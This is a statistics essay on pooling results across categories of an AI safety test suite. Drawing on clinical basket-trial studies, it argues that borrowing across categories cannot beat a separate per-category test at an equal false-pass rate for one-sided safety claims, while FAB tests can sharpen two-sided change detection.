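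Kopp-Schneider and colleagues accept that random outside data can increase power if they come from the same distribution as the new data. For a safety suite, that would mean all twelve categories have the same failure rate. An evaluator who knew this could pool the 360 trials and pass every category if at most 26 trials failed. At a common failure rate of 5%, the suite would pass 97% of the time, whereas a category tested separately would pass 21% of the time. If the assumption is wrong, however, the pooled rule doesn't protect against a bad category. With eleven categories at 1%, the twelfth could have a failure rate of 50% and still pass about 99% of the time.

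Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, dropped that assumption. They let the outside data vary at random but gave them their own true effect, unrelated to that of the new trial. In one simulation, an empirical Bayes method combined 25 new observations with 20 outside ones. When the outside treatment worked, the method had 87.5% power and an error rate of 11.3%, compared with the intended 2.5%. A test using only the new data would have had 90.1% power at that same 11.3% error rate. When the outside treatment had no effect, the method had 67.6% power and an error rate of 3.0%, and a test using only the new data would have had 73.0% power at that rate. They also proved that, for normally distributed data and a fixed amount of borrowing, power is always lower with borrowing than without it at the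 same error rate.

Neither paper extends the proof to every borrowing rule and to failure counts when the outside data are random. The extension below is new but uses only standard steps.

Let X be the number of failures in the category under test and Y the results of all the others. A borrowing rule gives a verdict for every combination of X and Y. For a fixed value y of Y, the rule is a test based on X alone, and its level a(y) is the probability that it passes a category exactly at the threshold. The overall false-pass rate is the average of a(Y) over the possible results of the other categories, and it has to stay at or below α whatever their true failure rates are.

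For a given safe failure rate, let β(a) be the highest power that any separate test of level a can have at that rate. If the trials in different categories are independent, observing Y = y does not change the distribution of X, so the rule's power given y is at most β(a(y)).

The function β is concave, which means that each further increase in the level buys less power than the one before. This follows from the order in which the Neyman–Pearson lemma admits counts. At a failure rate of 2%, each of the first 4.2 percentage points of false passes buys 12.9 points of power, and each of the next 14.1 buys only 2.4. (To reach a level in between, the evaluator would pass some borderline results at random.) Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function is never more than the function's value at the average. Therefore:

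average power ≤ average of β(a(Y)) ≤ β(average of a(Y)) ≤ β(α)

The last term is the power of the best separate test, so varying the level with results from other categories can lower power but never raise it. Suppose good results elsewhere raise the level to 8% and bad ones lower it to 2%, and each happens half the time. For a category with a failure rate of 2%, the best tests at those levels have 63% and 26% power, an average of 45%. A fixed level of 5% would give 56%.

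The inequality holds separately for every combination of true failure rates in the other categories. So if borrowing raises power above β(α) when the other categories are safe, it must also raise the false-pass rate above α in that case. Consider a rule that allows a category up to three failures if the other eleven have at most ten between them, and none otherwise. If all twelve categories are at the 10% threshold, the other eleven will produce about 33 failures and almost never as few as ten, so the false-pass rate is 4.2%. If the other eleven are instead at 1%, they will nearly always have ten or fewer, and the false-pass rate for the twelfth rises to 65%.

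Even a perfect result in the other categories does not justify a more lenient test. If their true failure rates were all zero, their 330 trials would certainly produce no failures. The level that the rule uses after that result must therefore be at most 5%, because no other result could occur to bring the average down.

### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if trials in different categories are independent, a single unknown number describes each category, the false-pass limit applies to every combination of true failure rates, and the claim is one-sided. A two-sided question has no uniformly most powerful test, so a prior can help by tilting the test towards the likelier side. However, *Smaller p-values via indirect information* (Hoff, 2019) shows that the limit of such tilting is the ordinary one-sided test.

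Results from different categories may not be independent if one faulty grader scores several categories, or if the prompts in one language are translations of those in another. Results from the other categories may then help an evaluator recognise bad luck in this category's trials, a possibility excluded by the proof's assumptions.

The second condition matters in clinical trials with a control group, because the response rate without treatment is also unknown. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues, 2025) simulated trials in younger patients that borrow from adult trials of six medicines. It compared each borrowing method with an ordinary test of the new data that had the same error rate, and power differed by less than one percentage point in 93.6% of these comparisons. The gains looked larger before error rates were matched.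 In one design for a drug against nausea after surgery, pooling the two age groups raised power from 11% to 60%. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* also compares methods at comparable error rates, for trials that add outside patients to their control group. The borrowing methods generally had less power than the tests without borrowing.

The largest gain in power that Fauvel and colleagues found at equal error rates was 10.9 points, in a lupus trial. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the ordinary test in that design was far from the best one. It had 57% power, while the most powerful test that uses a known control group response rate had 85%. The gain also depended on that response rate. When the true rate was up to five percentage points away from the assumed one, the borrowing method's error rate rose from 3.1% to as much as 5.5%.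 An ordinary test with a 5.5% error rate came within 1.7 points of the borrowing method's power.

If a safety test has no control group and its trials are independent, the failure rate is the only unknown. If the prompts are variants of a few templates, the correlation between trials is a second unknown, and data from other categories might help to estimate it. That would be different from using the other categories' failure rates as a prior.

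An evaluator is most likely to want to relax the third condition. Tarima, Calderazzo and Homan (2025), in *Large Sample Inference with Dynamic Information Borrowing*, compare several borrowing methods under three versions of it. If the error limit has to hold for every possible difference between the two data sources, they call borrowing "useless". If the analyst assumes no difference, pooling has the most power. If the analyst assumes only that the difference is below some bound, borrowing raises power for some differences within the bound and lowers it for others. *Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* (2022) likewise concludes that error rates will rise unless the analyst can assume something about how similar the sources are.

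Tarima and colleagues illustrate the three options with deaths among extremely preterm infants in Wisconsin, where 37 of 94 died. Their figures test whether mortality exceeds one third, although they word their claim as one about high survival. The Wisconsin data alone give a p-value of 0.116, which is not significant. Borrowing from a national figure of 38.4%, based on about 20,000 infants, lowers it to 0.042 if the state and national rates differ by at most 5%. The result stops being significant if the difference could be more than 8.7%. They took the 5% bound from expert opinion, and warn that it can't come from the data, since any estimate of the difference is less certain than the estimate for Wisconsin.

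In a safety suite, such a bound can largely determine whether a category passes. Suppose the evaluator assumes that no category's failure rate is more than five percentage points above the average of the others, and the other eleven show three failures in 330 trials. If the twelfth category were unsafe, with a failure rate of at least 10%, the others would have to average at least 5% and would show three or fewer failures in less than one in 10,000 evaluations. The twelfth category could therefore pass without any trials of its own. That verdict would be sound if the assumption were true, but evaluators test the category separately to find out whether it is an exception.

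Some trial designs relax the condition by controlling errors only in selected cases. *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials* distinguishes weak control, which limits the chance of any wrong success when the treatment works in none of the patient groups, from strong control, which limits that chance whichever groups the treatment works in. If a safety suite limited the false-pass rate only when all twelve categories are unsafe, the rule that allows three failures after good results elsewhere would comply, but it would still pass an unsafe category 65% of the time when the other eleven are safe.

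Kopp-Schneider and colleagues argue in their 2019 paper that a trial can gain power from borrowing only by giving up strict control of the error rate. They do not rule out borrowing, but say the decision should depend on whether the outside information can be trusted. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration acknowledges the trade-off between power and error control in draft guidance and has accepted historical control groups in some epilepsy trials, where the error rate can in principle reach 100%. An evaluator could make a similar choice for a safety suite, but should then report the false-pass rate for an unsafe category among safe ones. In the running example that rate is 65%, which readers would not learn from the stated test level of 5%.

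### The slack left by whole numbers

The zero-failure rule's false-pass rate is 0.8 percentage points below the permitted 5%, which is too small a margin to pass every category with one failure. In theory, a random number could decide which of those categories pass. If each had a 5.4% chance of passing, the false-pass rate would be exactly 5%, and power at a failure rate of 2% would rise from 54.5% to 56.3%.

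A borrowing rule can beat the zero-failure rule without breaking the limit only by using the other categories' results in place of the random number. The gain can't exceed that of the random number, which peaks at about two percentage points when the failure rate is 3.3%. The rule also can't be made lenient when the other categories look perfect, for the reason given above. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues consider random verdicts unacceptable in practice and leave the slack unused. Fauvel and colleagues use a random element for trials with yes-or-no outcomes, but only in the reference test, so that its error rate exactly matches that of the borrowing method.

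The slack is larger for some numbers of trials. With 45 trials and a threshold of 10%, allowing one failure gives a false-pass rate of 5.2%, just over the limit, so the evaluator again has to require zero failures. That rule has a false-pass rate of 0.9% and passes a category with a failure rate of 2% only 40% of the time. Using a random number to decide whether to pass a category with one failure could raise this to 75%. Running one more trial would raise it to 77%, because the evaluator can allow one failure in 46 trials. So before trying a more elaborate method, an evaluator should check whether a few extra trials would use up the slack.

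### Claims about all the categories at once

A recent result on basket trials, which test one treatment in several small patient groups, seems to contradict this. In *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials*, Sauer, Ritz and Kieser (2026) point out that Kopp-Schneider and colleagues' argument relies on a uniformly most powerful test, and prove that basket trials in general don't have one. A safety suite has the same structure, which might suggest that borrowing could raise power there too.

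Their proof concerns a joint hypothesis about all the groups. In the simplest case, there are two groups with normally distributed results. The null hypothesis is that the treatment works in neither, and the alternative is that it works in at least one. If it works only in the first group, the most powerful test uses only that group's data. If it works equally well in both, the most powerful test pools their data. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the most powerful test in each case is essentially unique. These two tests give different results on some data, so no test can be uniformly most powerful.

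The same conflict arises in the running example if the null hypothesis is that all twelve categories are at the 10% threshold, and the alternative is that at least one is below it and none is above. Suppose the evaluator pools the 360 trials and rejects the null hypothesis when there are at most 26 failures. If every category has a failure rate of 5%, this pooled test rejects the null hypothesis 97% of the time, compared with 21% for a test of one category chosen in advance. But if only one category is below the threshold, with a failure rate of 1%, the pooled test rejects the null hypothesis about 10% of the time, compared with 74% for a separate test of that category. Borrowing can help with this joint question, but how much to borrow depends on which of these situations the evaluator most wants to detect.

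A safety evaluation needs a verdict for each category, but rejecting the null hypothesis of a joint test shows only that some category is below the threshold, without identifying it. For a claim about Korean alone, the null hypothesis is that the Korean failure rate is at least 10%, whatever the rates in the other categories. The derivation with Jensen's inequality applies to that hypothesis, so the best test is the separate one. Sauer and colleagues likewise advise against borrowing if the error rate must stay within its limit in every group, though they recommend various degrees of borrowing for trials that can tolerate some extra error.

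## How often do borrowing models pass an unsafe category?

No borrowing rule can have more power than the best separate test at the same false-pass rate, so any extra power from the other categories also brings extra false passes. Statisticians have measured these extra false passes mostly in basket trials, which test a drug in several groups of patients, usually with different cancers that share a mutation. Each patient group corresponds to a category, and declaring the drug effective in a group corresponds to passing that category. One unsafe category among safe ones corresponds to a group in which the drug doesn't work when it does work in the others.

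*Basket trials in oncology* (Kasim, Bean and colleagues, 2023) found 146 basket trials and 41 papers proposing methods for them, but very few of the trials used a borrowing method. The evidence therefore comes mainly from simulations, where the researcher sets the true response rates and so can tell which successes are false.

### Five ways to decide how much to borrow

The simplest common method is the hierarchical model, which here assumes that the groups' response rates follow a normal distribution on the log-odds scale. Groups borrow more from each other when the distribution's variance, σ², is smaller. Because all groups share the same σ², the model can't borrow among the similar groups and leave out a single exception.

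A calibrated version replaces the prior on σ² with a formula:

σ² = exp(a + b · ln T)

T is the chi-squared statistic for homogeneity, which grows as the observed response rates move apart. The designer first simulates trials in which the drug works in every group, and chooses a and b so that the median T from those trials gives σ² = 1 (strong borrowing). The second point, σ² = 80 (hardly any borrowing), is set at the median T from simulated trials in which the drug works in only some groups, using the mixture of working and non-working groups that is hardest to recognise. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2023) used values of a and b that put these two points at T = 3.4 and T = 7.3. One clearly different group can therefore switch off borrowing for all of them. But because the upper point is a median, half of the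 trials with that hardest mixture will fall below it and borrow more than the designer intended.

The exchangeability-nonexchangeability model, or EXNEX, handles borrowing separately for each group. With probability π, a group's response rate comes from the common distribution of a hierarchical model, and with probability 1 − π it has its own prior. The data then update π. Designers usually start π at 0.5 because they seldom know in advance which groups belong together, as Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incorporating historic information to further improve power when conducting Bayesian information borrowing*.

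Data from small groups barely change that starting value. Daniells and colleagues' 2023 paper reanalyses VE-BASKET, a trial of the drug vemurafenib in which 8 of 20 lung cancer patients responded but none of 10 colorectal cancer patients did. EXNEX left the probability that the colorectal group belonged with the others at 0.50, the highest of the five groups. When analysed separately, the colorectal group had a 0.8% probability of a response rate above 15%, the rate at which the trial counted the drug as inactive. EXNEX raised this probability to 11%, and the hierarchical model raised it to 26%.

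Daniells and colleagues therefore propose a modified EXNEX with two further steps. If a group's observed response rate differs from that of every other group by more than a cut-off c, the model analyses it separately. For each remaining group, π is set by its similarity to the others:

π = average of (1 − H) over the other remaining groups

H is the Hellinger distance between two groups' posterior distributions, each based on that group's data alone. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the running example, the distance from a category with no failures in 30 trials is 0.34 for a category with one failure and 0.69 for a category with three.

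Fujikawa's design, which the 2025 paper classes as empirical Bayes, has no common distribution. It adds the other groups' data directly to a group's own, with a weight for each. If group j has r_j responders among n_j patients, the posterior for group i is

Beta( Σ ω_ij (1 + r_j), Σ ω_ij (1 + n_j − r_j) )

where both sums run over all groups, including i itself. A group's own data have weight 1. The weight of another group is its similarity to group i raised to a power ε, or zero if the result is not above a cut-off τ. Similarity is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Nothing limits the total. If eleven other categories of 30 trials each had a weight of only 0.5, the borrowed data would outweigh the category's own by more than five to one.

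### One ineffective group among effective ones

Daniells and colleagues based their simulations on VE-BASKET. They used five groups of 13 patients, the number the trial had planned, with a response rate of 15% where the drug doesn't work and 45% where it does. Under each method, a group passes if the posterior probability that its response rate exceeds 15% is above a cut-off. They set the cut-off separately for each method so that 10% of groups would pass if the drug worked in none of the five.

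The error rates stayed at 10% only in that case. When the drug worked in one group, an ineffective group passed 16.9% of the time under the hierarchical model and 11.8% of the time under EXNEX. Bayesian model averaging, which averages the results of every possible way of pooling the groups, had an error rate of 13.2%. With two to four effective groups, the hierarchical model's error rate ranged from 21.6% to 42.1%. The calibrated version kept its error rate to 10% when one group was effective, but detected that group only 81.1% of the time, compared with 88% when each group was analyzed separately.

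The most important case for safety testing is one ineffective group among four effective ones. The table shows each method's error rate in that case and its power when all five groups are effective. The last column is a new calculation of the power of the best separate test with the same error rate. That test decides some borderline results at random to match the rate exactly.

| Method | Ineffective group passes, other four effective | Power, all five effective | Power of a separate test with that error rate |
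|---|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis | 10% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Modified EXNEX, c = 0 | 11.2% | 89.8% | 89.7% |
| Modified EXNEX, c = 1/13 | 14.8% | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| EXNEX | 16.1% | 92.2% | 92.2% |

The last two columns agree to within simulation error. EXNEX gains about four percentage points of power over the separate analysis, but a separate test gains just as much if it is also allowed to pass 16.1% of ineffective groups. The version with c = 0 comes closest to the intended error rate because it borrows least, doing so only when two groups have identical observed response rates.

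Unequal group sizes raise error rates further. VE-BASKET enrolled between 7 and 20 patients per group. When the ineffective group had seven patients, its error rate rose to 27.6% under EXNEX and was 17.9% under the modified version with c = 1/13. Setting c = 0 left little or no gain in power, because groups of different sizes seldom have identical response rates.

Borrowing looks much better when results are averaged over many situations. In a further simulation, Daniells and colleagues drew each group's true response rate at random, either between 0% and 15% or between 35% and 50%. EXNEX then had an average error rate of 3.15% and 86.0% power, compared with 2.25% and 81.5% for the separate analysis. A simpler option, a separate test that requires at least four responders out of 13, would do about as well under the same conditions, with an average error rate of 2.9% and 86.1% power. Its error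 rate at a true response rate of exactly 15% is 11.8%, slightly above the target, but that rate does not depend on the other groups.

### Why the usual calibration doesn't protect this case

When the drug works in no group, the other groups' poor results lower the estimate for a group that does well by chance. Fewer groups then pass, so the designer can lower the cut-off and still meet the target error rate. But if the drug works in the other groups, their results raise the estimate for a lucky group where it doesn't work, and the lower cut-off lets even more such groups pass.

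*Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials* simulates trials with four groups of 20 patients, with response rates of 20% where the drug is ineffective and 35% where it is effective. The usual calibration sets the cut-offs for declaring success so that the chance of any false success is at most 5% when the drug works in none of the groups. A stricter calibration also applies that limit to five other scenarios, including the one where the drug is ineffective in only one group.

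| Calibration | Borrowing | Cut-off | Ineffective group passes, other three effective | Power, all four effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | None | 0.982 | 1.1% | 26% |
| Usual | Moderate | 0.946 | 8.7% | 54% |
| Usual | Strong | 0.964 | 33.9% | 79% |
| Strict | Moderate | 0.996 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Strict | Strong | 0.984 | 5.0% | 36% |

Under the strict calibration in the table, moderate borrowing has 40% power and the separate analysis has 26%. The error limit covers all four groups together, so the separate analysis effectively requires nine responders out of 20 and passes an ineffective group only about 1% of the time. If each group had its own 5% limit, as each category does in the running example, eight responders would be enough. The separate analysis would then also have 40% power, with an error rate of 3.2%, and neither figure would depend on the other groups.

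Under strict calibration, borrowing is also less likely than separate analysis to detect an effective group when few groups are effective. When one group was effective and three were not, moderate borrowing detected the effective group 17% of the time and strong borrowing 4%, compared with 27% for the separate analysis.

The review acknowledges a controversy over whether borrowing is useful in basket trials, and cites a 2013 paper by Freidlin and Korn on the question. One difficulty is that the spread between groups is hard to estimate from only a handful of them, and an estimate that is too low leads to excessive borrowing and more false successes.

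The review still favours moderate borrowing. It argues that a prior that encourages borrowing reflects a belief that the groups are alike, so a model's performance when they are alike should count for more. This is reasonable in an early trial, where a false success usually leads to a larger trial that can correct it. But a safety evaluation may be the last check before release.

### More methods at equal error rates

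Fauvel and colleagues, who found almost no gains in power at matched error rates, tested a wider range of methods. Each method borrowed from one fixed set of adult results, sometimes combined from two trials, rather than from parallel groups. When error rates were not matched, methods that borrowed the adult results in full declared an ineffective treatment successful between 77% and 100% of the time for four of the six medicines studied, because the adult evidence was so strong that the new trial hardly affected the conclusion.

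Methods that use the new data to decide whether to borrow lost power in small trials. Test-then-pool, for example, combines the two data sources unless they differ significantly. With 47 patients per arm, one version had up to 28 percentage points less power than an ordinary test with the same error rate. Another method, which sets the amount of borrowing to hold the error rate near 6.5%, did hold it there but lost up to 22 points of power. These losses shrank as the trials grew. In the design where test-then-pool did worst, the largest loss fell to 0.1 points with the largest sample.

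The most robust methods in the study were commensurate priors, which estimate how closely the new effect matches the old one and borrow more when the match is closer. In the typical case, they reduced the mean squared error by about 30% when the two effects agreed and did not increase it when the new treatment had no effect. However, they raised power by at most 1.5 points at equal error rates, which is not a meaningful advantage. They may therefore be a good choice for estimating a failure rate, but not for making it easier to pass a category.

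### The effect of more groups and more patients

Sauer and colleagues examined how the number and size of the groups affect Fujikawa's design. They simulated seven kinds of trial, with 3 to 20 groups of 15 to 54 patients. For each of twelve ways of weighing statistical power against errors, they searched for the best values of the exponent ε, the cut-off τ and the posterior probability needed for success.

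They graded each result by the chance of at least one false success in the trial. If no group responded and each was tested separately with a 2.5% error rate, this chance would be 7.3% for three groups and 20% for nine. The table shows how far above those reference values it could rise. The default is one of two settings that the design's inventors suggested. The cautious tuning maximises the chance of finding at least one effective group, but heavily penalises settings where any single group's error rate reaches 20%.

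| Groups | Patients per group | Default setting | Cautious tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | up to 2 times | up to 1.5 times |
| 4 | 20 | up to 3 times | up to 2 times |
| 4 | 36 | up to 2 times | up to 1.5 times |
| 3 | 54 | up to 3 times | up to 1.5 times |
| 8 | 15 | more than 3 times | up to 2 times |
| 9 | 23 | more than 3 times | no borrowing |
| 20 | 24 | up to 3 times | no borrowing |

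For nine groups, an error rate more than three times the reference means that at least one ineffective group could pass in over 61% of trials. The milder grade for 20 groups doesn't show that the method did better there, because the reference is already 40% and no error rate can exceed 120%. The inventors' other default setting, which has no similarity cut-off, received the worst grade in every kind of trial except those with 20 groups.

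In the two largest kinds of trial, none of the twelve goals led to any borrowing. Sauer and colleagues therefore recommend against borrowing in trials with at least eight groups and more than 200 patients in total. The running example, with 12 categories and 360 trials, falls within that range. More categories provide more data to borrow, and in Fujikawa's design the borrowed data can outweigh a group's own results. Sauer and colleagues note that some borrowing might still be worthwhile in a design that caps the total. Their result therefore doesn't rule out borrowing in large suites, but it does show that adding categories doesn't automatically make borrowing safer.

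Tuning probably matters more than the choice of model. Sauer and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which different borrowing methods performed similarly once optimised. Their advice to test groups separately when each has its own error limit applies to trials of any size.

### Why the results don't reveal the exception

All the safeguards in these models depend on the unsafe category looking different from the others. In the running example, a category at the 10% threshold shows at most one failure in 18% of runs, and those results look just like the results of safe categories.

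Suppose the other eleven categories have three failures in 330 trials, and the evaluator uses Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, to check whether the twelfth has a higher failure rate. The p-value is 0.30 with one failure in the twelfth category and 0.057 with two, so the difference is significant at the 5% level only with three or more. A category at the threshold has two failures or fewer 41% of the time. If the evaluator then pooled all 360 trials, there would be at most five failures in total, and the category would pass easily. Test-then-pool would therefore have a false-pass rate of 41%, about ten times that of the zero-failure rule.

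The homogeneity statistic, T, in the calibrated hierarchical model does no better. Suppose nine of the eleven other categories have no failures, one has one and one has two. The table shows how T for the whole suite depends on the twelfth category's result.

| Failures in the twelfth category | Homogeneity statistic T |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17.1 |
| 1 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 22.4 |

The twelve categories look more alike when the twelfth has one or two failures than when it has none. T measures the spread across all twelve, and much of that spread comes from chance failures in the safe categories.

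The exclusion step of the modified EXNEX assesses categories one by one. With c = 0, it analyses a category separately unless another has exactly the same observed failure rate. If the other eleven categories have a true failure rate of 1%, it excludes an unsafe category at the threshold about 75% of the time, but mostly when that category has several failures and looks bad anyway. When the unsafe category has one failure, there is a 94% chance that at least one safe category also has exactly one. Across the runs where it has no failures or one, the step keeps it in the borrowing pool 95% of the time.

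Fauvel and colleagues found a similar limit for estimation. With most methods, borrowing reduced the mean squared error only if the true effects differed by less than about 1.5 standard errors of the new trial's estimate. They say the new trial could hardly detect such a difference by itself. In the running example, the standard error for a category at the threshold is 5.5 percentage points, so failure rates of 1% and 10% differ by 1.6 standard errors. A category can therefore fail ten times as often as its neighbours and still be close to the limit.

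Adding more safe categories wouldn't solve the problem. They would improve the estimate of a typical category, but only the twelfth category's own trials can show whether it is typical. With 100 trials in each category, a category at the threshold would show two failures or fewer only 0.2% of the time, so the safeguards would have much more evidence to use. With that many trials, however, a separate test could allow four failures with a false-pass rate of 2.4%, and it would pass a category with a 1% failure rate 99.7% of the time.

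## Which questions about a category can be tested more sharply with the others' data?

Two-sided questions can be tested more sharply with the other categories' data. An evaluator may ask whether a category's failure rate differs from a reference value, or whether it has changed since the last release. A rise suggests weaker safeguards, while an unexpected fall may mean that a grader is missing failures. The null hypothesis is that there is no difference, so a type I error means reporting a difference that doesn't exist. Unlike a one-sided safety claim, a two-sided question has no uniformly most powerful test, so a prior estimated from the other categories can raise average power without raising the type I error rate.

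### No test is best in both directions

Let z be the observed difference from the reference value, measured in standard errors. If there is no true difference and the sample is large, z follows a standard normal distribution. All four tests in the table have a type I error rate of 5%. The last two columns give their power when the true difference is two standard errors.

| Test | Reports a difference when | Power, true increase | Power, true decrease |
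|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, for increases | z > 1.64 | 64% | 0.01% |
| One-sided, for decreases | z < −1.64 | 0.01% | 64% |
| Ordinary two-sided | z > 1.96 or z < −1.96 | 52% | 52% |
| FAB test, b = 1 | z > 1.68 or z < −2.68 | 62% | 25% |

Data from the other categories can sharpen a test if they show which direction to expect. The most powerful test for an increase has almost no power to detect a decrease, and vice versa. The ordinary two-sided test allows a 2.5% false-positive rate in each direction. The FAB test ("frequentist, assisted by Bayes") splits the same 5% unequally, in this example with 4.6% for increases and 0.4% for decreases because the prior points upwards. For a true difference of two standard errors, this split raises average power only if the difference is an increase more than about 71% of the time.

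### The FAB p-value

Hoff derives the best way to tilt the test when both the data and the prior are normal. Let y be the observed difference and σ its standard error. The prior for the true difference is normal, with mean μ and variance τ². Then y has mean 0 and variance σ² under the null hypothesis, and mean μ and variance σ² + τ² if the prior is right.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma again ranks the possible results by how much more probable they are under the alternative than under the null hypothesis. The alternative is now an average over all the differences that the prior allows, so the resulting test has the highest average power under that prior. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the ratio is

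[τ² / (2σ²(σ² + τ²))] · (y + μσ²/τ²)²

The ranking therefore depends only on the distance of y from −μσ²/τ². In standard errors, with z = y/σ, this distance is |z + b/2|, where

b = 2μσ/τ²

The ordinary two-sided test measures how far z is from zero. If μ is positive, the FAB test instead measures from a point below zero, so a positive z counts as more extreme than a negative z of the same size.

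The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result that ranks at least as high as the observed one. Suppose z is above −b/2. The result on the other side with the same rank is −z − b, so the p-value is the probability above z plus the probability below −z − b. With Φ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, this sum is Φ(−z) + Φ(−z − b). A formula that covers both sides is

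p = 1 − |Φ(z + b) − Φ(−z)|

With b = 0, it gives the ordinary two-sided p-value.

Suppose the previous release failed on 10% of trials in every category, according to a test large enough to leave little doubt. The new release fails on 6 of 30 Korean trials, or 20%, which is 10 percentage points more. If the true rate is still 10%, the standard error is 5.5 points, so z is about 1.8. In the other eleven categories, failure rates have risen by four points on average, and the estimated standard deviation of the true changes is 6.6 points. So b = 2 × 4 × 5.5 / 6.6², or about 1.

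The ordinary p-value for z = 1.8 is 0.072. The FAB p-value is 0.038, low enough to report a change at the 5% level. If Korean had instead shown no failures, z would have been −1.8, and the FAB p-value would have been 0.25. (These figures rely on the normal approximation, which is poor for so few failures. An exact test changes the verdict, as shown below.)

The formula also shows that a correct prior can at best halve the two-sided p-value. When z is positive, Φ(−z) is the one-sided p-value for an increase, which is 0.036 in the example, and the ordinary two-sided p-value is twice that. The FAB p-value is Φ(−z) + Φ(−z − b). The second term shrinks towards zero as b grows, so the sum approaches the one-sided p-value but never falls below it. If the evaluator fixed the direction of the claim in advance, as for a safety claim, the one-sided test already provides the full gain.

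The loss has no such limit when the prior favors the wrong direction. With b = 1, the p-value for z = −1.8 is more than three times the ordinary one, and for z = −3 it is about nine times as large, 0.024 instead of 0.0027. With b = 4, the p-value for z = −3 is 0.84, so a result that would normally be strong evidence of a decrease is far from significant.

### Error control when the prior is wrong

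A wrong prior reduces the test's power but doesn't raise its false-positive rate. For any fixed b, the p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, calculated from the null distribution of z. If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is therefore uniformly distributed, meaning that it falls below 5% exactly 5% of the time, below 1% exactly 1% of the time, and so on. The calculation doesn't use the true distribution of differences across categories, so it holds even if the model that links the categories is wrong.

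In practice, b comes from the other categories' results and would vary if the evaluator repeated the tests. If those results are independent of the category's own, observing b doesn't change the distribution of z. The error rate is then 5% for every possible b, and therefore 5% on average. The other categories' results only change how that 5% is divided between the two directions.

The protection disappears if b depends on the category's own result. An evaluator who looked at z first and then chose b = 1 for a positive result or b = −1 for a negative one would have an error rate of 9.3%. Leaving the category out of its own prior prevents this. For each category, the evaluator

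1. sets aside that category's trials and fits a hierarchical model to the differences in the other eleven;
2. takes the predicted difference μ and the spread τ from that model, with a regression on features of the category if there are enough categories to fit one;
3. calculates σ from the reference rate and the number of trials, and then b = 2μσ/τ²;
4. calculates z from the category's own trials and puts z and b into the formula.

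The evaluator may also believe that many categories haven't changed at all. Hoff shows that adding some probability of exactly zero difference to the prior doesn't change the test, because the results keep the same ranking.

A leave-one-out prior doesn't help if trials are dependent across categories, as they may be with translated prompts. The categories' p-values also depend on one another because each category's data help set b for the others, which matters for methods that combine the p-values.

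Fitting one model to all the categories would save work. In Hoff's simulation with 1,000 parameters, a single fit gave almost the same p-values as 1,000 separate fits. *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas* (2018) also suggests that one area has little influence when there are many. Twelve categories are too few to rely on this, because each one noticeably affects the fit.

The FAB test can also lose power in small suites. With few categories, the estimated spread τ is often zero. Unless μ is also zero, b is then infinite and the test becomes one-sided, in the direction that the other categories suggest. Its error rate is still 5%, but it can't detect a change in the opposite direction, however large. An evaluator with few categories should therefore set a lower limit on τ before seeing the results.

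### Results from schools and simulations

Hoff applied the method to reading scores from 684 American high schools, with a median of 21 tested students per school. For each school, Hoff tested whether the mean score differed from 50, the intended national average. Each school's prior came from a regression fitted to the other schools, with features such as enrolment, region, school type and participation in a free lunch programme. The FAB p-value was smaller than the ordinary one for 529 schools, or 77%, but the number of schools with a p-value below 0.05 rose only from 295 to 316. Nobody knows these schools' true means, so the increase can't be checked against them.

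The gain was larger when testing whether students' scores in the same schools were related to their families' socioeconomic status. The FAB p-value was below 0.05 in 245 schools, compared with 188 for the ordinary test. The true relationships seemed to vary little around a clearly positive average, so the FAB tests became almost one-sided. They would have been poor at detecting a negative relationship, but the ordinary test found only one school with a negative relationship at the 0.05 level, with a p-value of 0.04. Conditions would be similar in a safety suite if an update had shifted most categories in the same direction. If some categories had improved and others had got worse, μ would be close to zero and the FAB test would be close to the ordinary one.

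Hoff simulated 1,000 parameters in a row, as if along a chromosome, with long stretches where the true value was −1, 0 or 1. Each parameter had one observation with a standard error of 1, and its prior relied mainly on its neighbours. Using a procedure that limits the expected share of false findings to 20%, FAB p-values detected 7.7% of the true effects on average, compared with 2% for ordinary p-values. About 11% of the findings were false in both cases. The model behind the prior was deliberately wrong in assuming that the true values were normally distributed. But neighbours in this simulation nearly always had the same true value, and safety categories have no comparable order.

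Another simulation is closer to safety data because each outcome was yes or no. Hoff fitted logistic regressions with 30 coefficients, half of them truly zero. With 200 observations, 40% of the real effects had FAB p-values below 0.05, compared with 29% for the ordinary test. The error rates were 6% and 7%, slightly above the intended 5% because both tests relied on a normal approximation. With 800 or more observations, both rates were 5%.

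Data from earlier releases could also supply the prior. In *Smaller p-values in genomics studies using distilled historical information*, Bryan and Hoff (2020) took their prior from large existing datasets on cancer cell lines. They report more discoveries than with the classical test when the old data were relevant to the new study, and as many when they weren't. If a category has several measures, such as failure rates with and without jailbreaks, a version of the F-test in *Tests of Linear Hypotheses using Indirect Information* (2022) can test them together. It also takes its prior from the other categories and keeps an exact error rate.

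### Intervals, and priors that limit the loss

A confidence interval contains every reference value that a two-sided test would not reject, so the same method can shorten intervals. *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (2016) constructs each group's interval using a prior based on the other groups. Each 95% interval contains its group's true value 95% of the time, whatever that value is. *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas* warns that the coverage of ordinary empirical Bayes intervals for a particular group can differ substantially from 95%.

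Such an interval can't make a safety claim easier to support, because its upper end is never lower than the one-sided 95% upper bound from the category's own data. This holds for the same reason that the FAB p-value can't be smaller than the one-sided p-value.

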